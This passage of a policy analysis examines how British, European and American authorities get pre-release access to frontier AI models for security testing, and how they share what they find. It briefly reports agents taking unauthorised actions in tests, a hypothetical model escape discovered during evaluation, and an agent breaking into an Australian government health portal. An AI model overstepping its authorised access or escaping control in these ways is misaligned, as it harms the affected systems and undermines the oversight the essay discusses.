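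Two other explanations are weaker. The lawyer Preston Byrne blamed Britain's regulation of online speech, but that regulation already existed in April, when AISI had access. The evidence also counts against the idea that Anthropic was punishing AISI for reporting in August that agents had taken unauthorised actions in its tests. AISI had caught OpenAI's agents too, yet OpenAI continued to share models, as did Anthropic in November.

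Two companies made so few decisions that no explanation can be tested properly. Most plausibly, AISI's skill and contacts got it access first, but neither protected that access once it became a matter for the US government.

### Power, contacts and proximity

The UK's November tests are the best example of what an authority can do with contacts alone. The AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months working with the security firm SpecterOps to build Zero Energy, a simulated company network that is AISI's hardest cyber range so far. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the range had no planned route in, unlike earlier ones, and AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

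GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. An attempt typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, and the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, typically taking 42.6 hours. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reported that the prime minister received the findings before they were published and before he gave a speech on keeping AI under human control. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that the National Cyber Security Centre told British organisations to take old systems offline and to treat any assessment of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date. No EU body is known to have issued similar national advice based on a pre-release test.

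But AISI could not have delayed the release. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra within days of the tests ending, with safeguards and extra vetting for riskier uses. AISI had a lead time of about 7 days, but it published its results on 1 December, about two weeks after the launch, so a hospital that relied on its public warning had a lead time of about −14 days. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for almost three months by then. AISI had tested that model before release too, but its hardest test, the new range, may not have been ready, which would have limited the value of early access.

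The EU has roughly the opposite strengths. The Commission can fine developers, which no British body can do under comparable rules, but it had trouble getting useful information beforehand. The lack of an obvious recipient also made the Mythos talks harder. In May, Regnier named ENISA, the AI Office and a Commission department as candidates to receive OpenAI's model and said no choice had been made. Mythos 5 eventually went to ENISA, although the AI Office has the enforcement powers. ENISA can share its findings, but officials deciding whether to restrict a model would then depend on another body's tests.

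CAISI's closeness to US developers has brought it information but little influence. The US government does have influence over them. It shut down two Anthropic models in June and got at least one company to keep a model from a close ally, apparently without a formal order. CAISI had little say in the first case and doesn't appear in accounts of the second, where the request came from the White House.

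The White House had a reasonable motive for its request. If a new model can break into government networks, officials want to fix them before sharing copies or access abroad. The objection is that letting a few British evaluators use a model is very different from releasing it, and that AISI sometimes finds weaknesses that American testers haven't reported. A US-first rule can deprive the American government of those findings.

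It also takes time. In the earlier example, a testing institute discovers the escape on 11 May, seven days before the release. If that institute had to wait for a ten-day American review before starting, it would discover the escape on 21 May, three days after the release. The developer could avoid this by postponing the release or letting both institutes test at once.

### The cost of having few channels

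An authority without access to a model has to work from other people's accounts of it. The AI Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, told the European Parliament on 6 May that "in our analysis of the model" Mythos had significant capabilities, but she confirmed in the same hearing that her office's talks hadn't produced access. Her analysis must therefore have relied on Anthropic's statements, AISI's publications and other reports. Her conclusion was right, but she couldn't independently check details such as Anthropic's statement that the model had found thousands of unknown flaws. ActuIA points out that no outside European body could audit that figure.

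Developers' public statements can still help authorities that have no contacts. Before it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. At that level, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from a general instruction. All governments could read this announcement at the same time. In December, AISI's results supported the rating for both GPT-6 Astra and its successor. Until then, other governments mostly had to rely on OpenAI's own assessment.

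Having few channels also weakens an authority in negotiations. When a journalist asked in May whether the Commission had requested Mythos, Regnier avoided the question and said that an outcome like the one with OpenAI would be ideal. If the Commission had made a public request and Anthropic had refused, it would have been embarrassing three months before the Commission gained its powers. British officials were also careful, and the government's public statements praised its cooperation with Anthropic even though the Financial Times reported alarm in Whitehall about Mythos 5.1. AISI depends on Anthropic for access to the company's next model, so a public complaint could have done AISI more harm than good.

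Standard procedures would reduce this dependence. Organisations can now apply for Mythos 5.2 through Anthropic's verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). An agency with no contacts at the company can at least apply. But Anthropic still decides whether to approve the application, and the agency will usually get the model after release.

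A developer's reluctance can also give a competitor an opening. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who led the talks for OpenAI, wrote to the Commission offering access and said the company had begun contacting member states. OpenAI presented itself as the helpful company while its competitor was under attack in the Parliament, and apparently gave up little to do so. The offer was also valuable to the EU, as ENISA later received OpenAI's most advanced models, including GPT-6 Astra, a Commission spokesman said in Capital's *UE obține acces la Mythos 5*.

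A regulator with only one friendly developer risks learning mostly about that developer's models and becoming reluctant to offend it. There is little sign of this so far, since by December the Commission was planning proceedings against OpenAI as well as Anthropic. But ENISA received GPT-6 Astra only about a week after launch, so even OpenAI, the friendlier company, gave the EU no lead time on that model.

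Some European officials doubted that access mattered as much as the headlines suggested. Despina Spanou, a senior Commission official, told the Parliament that the discussion was not all about Mythos, and that Europe should also get the basics of cybersecurity right. Peter Haigh of the British cyber security centre similarly said in December that none of the centre's advice was new, but that it had become more urgent. An agency doesn't need to test a model to know that old, unpatched systems should be taken offline. Access is more useful for deciding what to do first and for persuading people to pay for it. It matters much more for dangers such as deception, which have no standard fixes.

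### Learning from allied governments

An authority that can't get access to a model can ask a friendly government that has it. The British and American institutes have the closest such arrangement. In April 2024 their governments signed a memorandum of understanding that the institutes would share information on models' capabilities and risks, jointly test at least one publicly available model, and explore staff exchanges. Late that year the institutes published joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

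In theory, this arrangement should have reduced the effect of losing access to Mythos 5.1, because CAISI could have shared its results if it tested the model. Neither government has said whether it did. A memorandum of this kind isn't legally binding, and the US government had promised to share information but was also asking developers to hold models back. CAISI was poorly placed to work around a White House request on behalf of its British partner.

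In November 2024, the UK, the US, Japan, the European Commission and six other members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The Commission takes part through its AI Office. The network lets specialists compare methods, which can improve their tests, but it doesn't give members access to unreleased models. Its early joint exercises used models already available to the public.

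The network was set up to compare test methods, so it was unlikely to catch an intrusion like the one in June 2026 while it was happening. That month, an OpenAI agent got into a government health data portal in Australia, another founding member. Australian officials disclosed this only on 23 September, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*.

Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation, sees a political problem as well. He argues that the US increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and that Washington could see a British-led network that depends on early access to American models as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. The request to withhold models from AISI fits this argument, although the reversal in October suggests that American officials can also see some benefit in British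 tests.

Confidentiality terms and classified testing limit what the institutes can pass on, even between governments that trust each other. Published reports avoid these limits but arrive late. AISI published its Zero Energy results 18 days after it finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra. On the same schedule, news of the escape that the institute discovers on 11 May would reach other governments on 29 May, 11 days after the release. A confidential call on the day of the discovery would give them seven days' notice before the release.

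Sharing information could in principle combine British access with European powers. If AISI told the AI Office that an unreleased model could escape, the AI Office could demand documents from the developer or consider interim measures. But the UK would risk its own early warning by sharing, because a developer that expected that a voluntary UK test could lead to an EU fine would hesitate to give AISI its next model.

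A narrower agreement might avoid much of that risk. Developers could allow AISI to alert a short list of allied cybersecurity agencies within a day or two of discovering a danger that defenders can act on, such as a new way for models to break into common networks. ENISA and BSI would be obvious candidates, because they help protect networks and have no power to fine developers under the AI Act. The alert could describe what to repair without revealing how the model works. Developers would have less reason to refuse this agreement, although the AI Office would still have to get enforcement evidence another way.
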